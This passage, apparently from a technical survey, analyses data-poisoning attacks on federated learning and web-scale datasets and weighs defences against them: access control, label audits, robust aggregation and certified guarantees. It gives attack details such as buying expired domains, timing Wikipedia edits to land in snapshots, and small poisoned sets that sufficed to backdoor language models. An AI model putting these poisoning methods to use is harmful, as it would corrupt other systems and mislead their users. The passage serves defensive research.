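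The main difficulty for such malware is deciding how far to push an update without seeing other clients' updates. XFED estimates this from how far the shared model moved between past rounds, then pushes against the honest direction by a similar amount. In tests on MNIST, it defeated five of the defences with 5% of clients malicious. Coordination therefore seems less important than earlier attacks suggested, which removes one of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues had counted.

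Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. However, their main experiments use 1% to 30% malicious clients, usually 20%, so they don't test the compromise rates behind that conclusion. In their simulation of 50,000 phones with 500 per round, 20% puts about 100 malicious clients in every round. At 0.1%, about 60% of rounds would have none.

The other replies have the same gap. Chen and colleagues also start at 1%, Mozaffari and colleagues start at 5%, and the collapse that Cao and Gong report occurs at 1%. These papers give reasons to think that attackers could exceed 0.1%, but little new evidence about what happens if they can't, so the results of Shejwalkar and colleagues on data poisoning in very large federations still stand.

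### One member of a small federation

The low percentages don't apply to federations of hospitals or banks. If ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data, an attacker that controls one has k = 10%, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for phones. Every hospital takes part in every round, so random selection offers no protection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that organisations are much harder to break into. Professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside for a long time to keep forging updates. A member that attacked the others would risk its contract with them and possibly criminal charges. They therefore consider forged updates impractical here and study only customers or patients who supply bad data to their own bank or hospital.

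Their experiment used 50 organisations and two ways of placing the bad data. In their example, 50 malicious users either supply one organisation each or all supply the same one, filling it completely. This is one of the few tests to change the placement of corruption while keeping the amount fixed. Neither placement had any real effect under plain averaging, so the test can't show which is worse.

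One organisation is 2% of a federation of 50, but 20% of a federation of five. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, poisoning two of ten clients did clear damage under plain averaging. Mouri and colleagues argue that breaching several secure networks is extremely difficult, but in a small federation the attacker may need only one network, or one employee who can edit its records. The case for safety then depends on every member being secure.

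### Buying access to web-scale data

Outside federated learning, researchers have measured write access more directly. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and choose which images later downloads will get from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of images.

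The next table shows the share of each collection that $1,000 would buy. These shares are lower limits, and the last column gives each share multiplied by the size of its collection.

| Collection and year of release | Images on lapsed sites | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 200 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M, 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
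| LAION-400M, 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |

Older collections tend to have more sites whose domain names have lapsed, but even COYO-700M had some on the day of its release, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year. The same money generally buys control of far more images in a large collection than in a small one, though they make up a smaller share of the total. An attack that needs a fixed number of images may therefore cost less against the large collection.

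This attacker can change the images but not the captions that serve as labels, the opposite of a label flipper. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They selected which images to replace by their captions, from sites an attacker could buy for $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

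Brief access can also be enough. Many language data sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. If a false edit is online when the snapshot reaches the article, it stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, their estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

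The 6.5% is closer to a success rate, averaged over all articles with one attempt at each, than to the share that one attacker could control, because limits on editing would stop anyone from attempting them all. At that rate, an attacker would have to edit about 3,850 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a snapshot, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

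### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

In their web-scale demonstrations, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domain names and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images from those domains and made no edits to Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one site had changed its owner and its images, but the new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. They also checked a few thousand sites in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious, but they used copies downloaded no later than August 2022, so the check can't rule out attacks since then. In 2023, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set.

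People have already abused these kinds of access for purposes other than poisoning models. Criminals have bought lapsed domain names to spread malware and steal data, and vandals regularly insert false material into Wikipedia. Facebook removed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, according to a news report that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite. These cases make large-scale access plausible, but they don't show that anyone has used it to corrupt a model.

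Both sides of the dispute over production federated systems argue from simulations, assumed prices and malware used for other purposes. Neither cites a documented poisoning of such a system. We can infer little from this about how often these attacks occur, because an operator could easily miss one that lowered accuracy by only a few points.

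## Dividing a defence between access control, label checks and robust aggregation

An operator has to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks, and on which defences, even if it can't tell how often attacks happen. The usual defences limit different things. Admission checks, device attestation and caps on each client's weight limit write access, k. Label audits, duplicate labelling and data cleaning limit the local flip budget, b. Robust aggregation limits the influence of clients whose updates stand out, and withholding the model limits how well an attacker can choose its flips.

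An attacker can reach more clients if b is limited, or flip more labels on each client if k is limited, so the value of each defence depends on which others are already in place.

### Limiting who takes part and how much each client counts

At the prices that Mozaffari and colleagues assumed, admission checks that keep out fake clients raise the price of a client for an attacker from $1 to $100.

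In device attestation, the phone's hardware produces a signed proof that the device is running unmodified software. The proof doesn't cover the data, so a phone that runs the genuine app on false labels still passes. Attestation therefore limits a Byzantine client to poisoning its data. This helps a lot under plain averaging, where a single forged update can ruin the model.

A server with trusted hardware still needs admission checks. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), a protected area of the server's processor picks clients at random as auditors, some of which may be corrupt. With 11 auditors, corrupt clients would form a majority in about 0.03% of draws if they made up 10% of all clients, and in about 8% if they made up 30%.

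Caps on weight matter most when the server weights clients by the number of examples they report. In the earlier example of phones that each report 100 times the usual number, a cap at five times the usual number would cut the attacker's weight from about 9% to 0.5%. If one hospital has 50,000 records and nine others have 5,000 each, a cap of 10,000 would lower the large hospital's weight from 53% to 18%. However, the model would then learn less from the largest contributor, which is usually honest.

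An operator might prefer to weight clients by a score for how much they seem to improve the model, but clients can manipulate such scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single client can greatly inflate its score without lowering the model's accuracy. The client adds a small batch of generated examples from classes that are rare or missing in its own data. An attacker could use this method to gain weight before poisoning the model.

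### How many labels to check

An attacker flips 10,000 of a million labels, spread over 10 clients in placement A, 100 in B and 1,000 in C. Suppose an auditor checks randomly chosen labels on each client and always recognises a false one. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false label on a given poisoned client.

| Placement | False labels on each poisoned client | Checks per client | Checks to cover all 1,000 clients |
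|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 of 1,000 | 29 | 29,000 |
| C | 10 of 1,000 | about 260 | about 260,000 |

For B, each check misses with probability 0.9, so the chance that 29 checks all miss is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. For C, the auditor has to check about a quarter of the client's data.

Detecting that the pool contains some false labels takes far fewer checks. Because ρ is 1% in all three placements, a random sample of about 300 labels from the whole pool has a 95% chance of including at least one false label, whichever placement the attacker used. The auditor would find three on average, but three in 300 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9% and doesn't show how the attacker placed its flips.

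Checking a few more labels from the clients where the false ones turned up would help distinguish A from C. In A, all of those labels would also be false, whereas in C, those clients would have false labels at about the same rate as any others.

If 3% of honest labels are wrong by mistake, checking 29 labels per client will find at least one error in 59% of honest clients. A single false label is then no longer evidence of an attack, so the auditor needs a threshold. Checking 100 labels per client and flagging any client with eight or more errors would catch about 96% of the poisoned clients in B, which now have 13% of their labels wrong, but would also flag about ten of the 900 honest clients.

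No threshold works for C. Even if the auditor checked all 1,000 labels on each client, the number of honest mistakes would typically vary by about five from an average of 30. The attack in C adds ten wrong labels to every client, which is too few to stand out. The only sign of it is a rise in the whole pool's error rate from 3% to 4%. Detecting that rise reliably takes about 3,600 checks instead of 300, and the operator must already know the honest error rate fairly precisely.

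### Checks that the client runs on itself

In federated learning, any check of the labels has to happen on the clients. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each client measure how often the current shared model agrees with the client's local labels and report that single accuracy figure to the server. The server lowers its trust in clients that report below-average accuracy, by an amount that grows with the square of the gap, and excludes clients whose trust scores stay low.

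In the test, 40% of clients were malicious, and each swapped all its labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). The table shows test accuracy averaged over all training rounds.

| Data | Plain averaging | Median | Best of eight rivals | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar clients | 51.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, differing clients | 54.0% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 47.2% | 63.9% | 70.3% | 70.1% |

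AntiFLipper was no more accurate than the best competing defence, but it was faster. On CIFAR-10 it saved the server about 0.3 seconds per round, although each client had to do extra work.

The squared penalty makes the method much better at detecting concentrated flips than thinly spread ones. Suppose the shared model is right on 95% of correctly labelled examples. A poisoned client in A reports an accuracy near zero, 94 points below the average. In B the gap is about 9 points, so the penalty is roughly 120 times smaller. In C every client reports the same slightly lower accuracy, so none is penalised.

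The method also relies on attestation, because a client that can forge its accuracy report can send the average. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee against clients that flip only part of their labels. An honest client with unusual data may also report low accuracy for long enough that the server excludes it.

### When the labels are right and the samples are wrong

The audit figures are based on the assumption that a checker recognises every corrupted example. This is reasonable for a picture of a dog labelled as a cat, but not for an image that an attacker has subtly altered and left correctly labelled. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images. If a checker recognises only 14%, placement B needs 213 checks instead of 29.

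Han and colleagues therefore use a few examples that experts have examined closely, some clean and some poisoned. An image model trained on a separate data set measures how similar each training image is to these verified examples, and those most similar to the image count most in deciding whether it is poisoned. When 500 images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture, the method found at least 480 of them. The attack then succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the operator lost less than 2% of the training set. The number of verified clean examples mattered less than how evenly they covered the classes.

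This only works for an operator that has already caught some poison. Many other cleaning methods compare the data with examples the operator believes are clean, and Han and colleagues point out how fragile that belief is. A single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such detector worse than random guessing.

Cleaning the training data may also fail when the defender knows what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning of language models can survive such defences. Those it tested included rewriting every response with another model and filtering with a model that had a full description of the attack.

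### What robust aggregation costs

Robust rules work best against placement A, where whole clients stand out, but many of these rules need information that the operator may not have. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Krum and the trimmed mean must be told how many clients are malicious, and that robust rules weaken when that number is high. Its method groups clients by the similarity of their updates. If it finds more than one group, it splits the clients in two and discards the smaller part. It then applies a robust rule to the rest. The method has no malicious group to find when every client has a few false labels, as in placement C.

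Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn a profile of honest updates during the first rounds of training, which they assume are free of attackers. The server then rejects updates that don't fit the profile. This raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. But the assumption excludes the most practical kind of data poisoning, one-time label flipping. The attacker is already present in the first rounds, so its updates could become part of the profile.

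Other rules, such as FLTrust, require clean reference data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) extends FLTrust by grouping clients with similar data and giving each group its own trusted set. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 50% over FLTrust against two kinds of forged update.

It brought no such gain against label flipping. On Fashion-MNIST under that attack, plain averaging reached 89.4% accuracy, FLTrust 88.1% and FoggyTrust 87.8%, differences small enough to be partly noise. Plain averaging was also the most accurate rule on wildlife photographs from three African regions, without an attack and under both attacks tested.

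The reference data also take work to collect, since ten groups with 100 trusted examples each need 1,000 in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez reduced this to ten per group, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.3% to 78.8% even without an attack. In a federation of ten institutions, the same 1,000 verified labels would cover an audit of 100 labels at each one, which is probably a better use of them if false labels are the main worry.

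### Label checks raise the price of access

An operator has to compare these defences on a common scale. One reasonable scale is V, the least that an attacker must spend to cause a given amount of harm:

V = the minimum of cost(k, b) over all k and b for which harm(k, b) ≥ h.

The attacker picks the cheapest mix of access and flips, and the defender should spend its next dollar wherever it raises V the most.

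Suppose a federation uses plain averaging and has 1,000 clients with 1,000 labels each, and honest clients make no labelling errors. The operator checks n random labels on every client and excludes any client if one of its checked labels is false. The attacker wants to do as much harm as 10,000 random flips would. A client with a share b of its labels flipped passes the check with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so the expected share of its labels that are false and remain in training is b(1 − b)ⁿ. For random flips, that share is largest at b = 1/(n + 1).

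The last column is for an attacker that sees the model and picks the most harmful flips. The gains follow the exponential distribution used earlier.

| Labels checked per client | Best b for random flips | Clients needed, random flips | Clients needed, selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 21 |
| 9 | 10% | 258 | 75 |
| 29 | 3.3% | 802 | 178 |
| 99 | 1% | about 2,700 | 475 |

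If the attacker flips labels at random, a single check per client forces it to reach four times as many clients. With 99 checks, it would need more clients than the federation has. Besides finding false labels, label checks therefore force the attacker to spread its flips across more clients, which makes spending on access control more effective.

At $100 per client and nine checks, the random flipper pays about $25,800. Adding 20 checks per client raises this by $54,400, to about $80,200, while doubling the price of a client raises it by only $25,800. The operator should therefore buy the extra checks, 20,000 in total, unless they cost more than about twice as much as the measure that doubles the price. If fake clients are available at $1 each, the attack costs only $802 even with 29 checks, so the operator should first keep out fake clients.

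Choosing which labels to flip cuts the number of clients an attacker needs by more than three quarters at 29 checks, because an attacker that has to spread its flips can choose them from a larger pool. The operator can reduce this advantage by withholding the model. This helps only in combination with label checks, because without them the attacker flips every label it reaches and gains nothing by selecting. Withholding the model is also difficult in federated learning, where clients need the model to train it, and an attacker may train a substitute.

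Honest labelling errors help the attacker. If 3% of honest labels are wrong and the threshold is eight errors in 100 checks, an attacker who flips labels at random does best by flipping about 4% of each client's labels. The attack then needs about 420 clients, compared with about 2,700 when there are no honest errors to mask the flips.

### Games between an attacker and a defender

Increasing the resources an attack requires may not always help the defender, although the rule above assumes it does. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) suggests this with a game in which attacking and defending both use resources. Vehicles jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The attacker alters 10% of the harmless messages on some vehicles to resemble malicious ones, without changing their labels. The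 defence scores each message for a mismatch between its content and its label, then relabels or removes the most suspicious ones.

The attacker chooses whether to attack, at a cost c_A, and the defender chooses whether to defend, at a cost c_D. The attack succeeds with probability r_A without the defence and r_D with it. If c_A lies between r_D and r_A, and c_D is less than r_A − r_D, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability c_D/(r_A − r_D), and the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/(r_A − r_D).

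Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 10% of the time with it, and the costs of attacking and defending are c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.14. The attacker then attacks 20% of the time and the defender defends 71% of the time. Doubling the cost of attacking to 0.6 lowers the frequency of defence to 29%, but the attacker still attacks 20% of the time and the defender's average loss stays at 0.16. Halving the cost of defending halves both the frequency of attacks and the defender's average loss.

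In this game, raising the attacker's cost doesn't benefit the defender until the cost exceeds what the attack is worth, at which point the attacks stop. Raising V is therefore a sounder rule for an operator that faces many attackers with different budgets, since each increase deters some of them, than for one that faces a single determined attacker whose gain is known.

Sagduyu and colleagues fix the number of attacked vehicles and the share of altered messages, so their attacker can't trade k against b. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) models a defender that doesn't know which attack it will face. The defender commits to a policy in advance, and in the simplest version it trains that policy to do well on average over a range of possible attacks. Solving the allocation problem would require combining this uncertainty with an attacker that chooses both k and b.

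### Guarantees counted in clients or in samples

Certified defences prove that a prediction won't change as long as the attacker stays below a stated limit. One such defence divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, which at worst moves one vote from the right answer to the runner-up. A prediction that wins by at least 2m votes is therefore safe from any m malicious clients.

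Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARVY-FL* with 100 clients that each held only two kinds of digit. They grouped clients with different digits so that each of the 20 groups covered all ten. With this grouping, more than 80% of test images were certified against up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two when the groups were random. The drawback is having to train 20 separate models, each on the data of five clients.

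In the same tests, the certified accuracy of a single shared model fell to nearly zero with one malicious client. This follows from the definition, because a single model has only one vote and can't reach the required two-vote margin. The paper's backdoor attack with forged updates is better evidence of harm, since it succeeded nearly every time against the single model with one to three malicious clients.

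Grouping clients by their data could also let a malicious client influence how the server forms the groups, because the server infers what data each client holds from its first update. The proof assumes that a malicious client affects only its own group. Random groups give weaker certificates but avoid this problem.

Differential privacy offers another kind of certificate. The server shortens long updates and adds random noise, so that replacing one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove that a prediction then survives any number of malicious clients below

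K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)],

where F₁ and F₂ are the average confidence in the most likely class and the runner-up. In their test on two MNIST digits with 200 clients, the best setting was about ε = 0.63, with δ = 0.0029. Confidences of 97% and 3% give K = 2.7, which covers two malicious clients. Even perfect confidence gives only 4.5. A smaller ε would raise K at the same confidence, but it requires more noise, which makes the model less confident. Differences between clients also lowered the certified number.

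Estimating the average confidences took up to 1,000 complete training runs. Each run also uses the clients' private data again, which weakens the privacy protection.

Xie and colleagues prove the same formula for individual examples, with noise added during each client's training. On MNIST, at ε of about 0.4, the client-level certificate covered about five clients, which held roughly 1,250 examples in total, while the example-level certificate covered about 12 examples. The comparison is approximate because the set-ups differed.

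Which certificate is stronger depends on how the attacker spreads the poisoned examples across clients. An attacker that poisons 250 examples on one client stays within the limit of five clients but far exceeds the limit of 12 examples. One that flips a single label on each of 12 clients stays within the example limit but exceeds the client limit. An operator should count clients if it expects a few dishonest members, and examples if it expects a little bad data spread across many clients.

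What voting can guarantee for the three placements also depends on this choice of unit. With 1,000 clients in 200 groups, a prediction is safe from the ten clients in A if it wins by at least 20 votes. In B it would have to win all 200 votes. In C no margin guarantees safety, even though each group has only 1% false labels and would probably vote as before.

Other certificates hold up to a given number of changed examples and apply to centralised training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers an attacker that can change a small number of examples by any amount, whereas related earlier work covered small changes to every example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further by giving sound and complete certificates for standard training procedures. A sound method never certifies a prediction that an attack could change, and a complete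 one certifies every prediction that no attack could change.

### When the assumed limit is wrong

Some learning methods require an upper limit, set in advance, on how many labels an attacker might flip. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the learner acts, receives one human comparison per episode, and must assume that at most C comparisons are reversed. It gives less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about, so no single flip can shift its estimate by more than a fixed amount. It then widens its margin of error by C times that amount.

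Setting the limit too high increases the guaranteed loss, which includes a term proportional to C, while setting it too low makes the learner overconfident. Ni and Lai compared their method with one that assumed no flips, over 6,000 episodes and ten trials. With 60 flips, the true values stayed within the margin of error of the method that assumed no flips in only eight trials. With 80 flips, or 1.3% of all comparisons, they fell outside it in every trial. When the learner also had to learn how its environment worked, 60 flips were enough to make the margin of error fail in every trial.

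The overconfident method still sometimes performed better, because its narrower margins made it less cautious. An operator who looked only at results might therefore not notice that the method's guarantee no longer held.

A defender can also estimate the limit from the data. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates the number of malicious clients and proves a bound on the probability that the estimate is wrong. An audit can do something similar for labels. If 300 checks find three false labels, the best estimate is 60 false labels in 6,000 comparisons, but the plausible range extends to about 2.9%, or 174. Using that upper end would nearly triple the penalty term. More checks would narrow the range.

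### Large federations of phones

The operator of a keyboard model can't audit what people type without giving up the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. The operator should therefore assume that a compromised phone has b = 100% and spend most of its budget on limiting k. It should start with identity checks, because fake clients are the easiest way in, then add attestation and a cap on how much data each phone gets credit for.

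With those in place, plain averaging is a reasonable choice against attacks on overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. The server should still limit the length of every update, in case an attacker gets past attestation. When Xie and colleagues limited the length and added noise, attackers that enlarged their updates 50 or 100 times did about as much harm as those that didn't. Plain averaging is harder to justify against backdoors, some of which still worked in Chen and colleagues' more realistic simulations, although the smallest share of malicious clients in those simulations was 1%.

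### Small federations of institutions

A single member of a ten-hospital federation has k = 10% or more from the day it joins, so admission checks can do little once the members have been chosen. Label checks are feasible, since auditing 100 labels at each of the ten hospitals takes 1,000 checks. If 3% of labels are honest errors and a hospital is flagged for eight or more wrong labels, the audit would catch a hospital with 10% flipped labels about 96% of the time. It would also have about a 9% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other nine.

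Random audits can miss attacks on rare classes. If a hospital relabels all 20 cases of a rare disease among 5,000 records, b is only 0.4%, and 100 random checks have a 33% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also compare each disease's case count with other records, such as prescriptions.

If the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, robust aggregation is a poor substitute for these checks. Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging was more accurate under label flipping in that situation. If the hospitals' data are similar, a robust rule has little downside and is worth adding. Hospitals that use plain averaging also need attestation or a limit on update length.

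### Crowd labelling

A company that pays strangers to label a fixed dataset can see every label. The labellers don't need to see the model, so the company can withhold it, leaving an attacker to guess which label flips would do the most harm.

Duplicate labelling is the most useful measure here. Suppose three randomly chosen people label each item and the majority decides. This triples the amount of labelling, but if 10% of labellers are malicious and the honest ones make no mistakes, attackers hold a majority on only 2.8% of items. With 30% malicious labellers, the figure rises to 21.6%, so the company should also keep the malicious share low by limiting how many items one account may label and making new accounts hard to create.

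Random assignment matters as much as the number of labels per item. If an attacker with several accounts could choose which items to label, it would use all the accounts on the same items and win the vote on each. Honest people often disagree about preference data, so a minority vote there is weak evidence of an attack. The company may do better to estimate an upper limit on the number of flipped labels and use a learner like Ni and Lai's.
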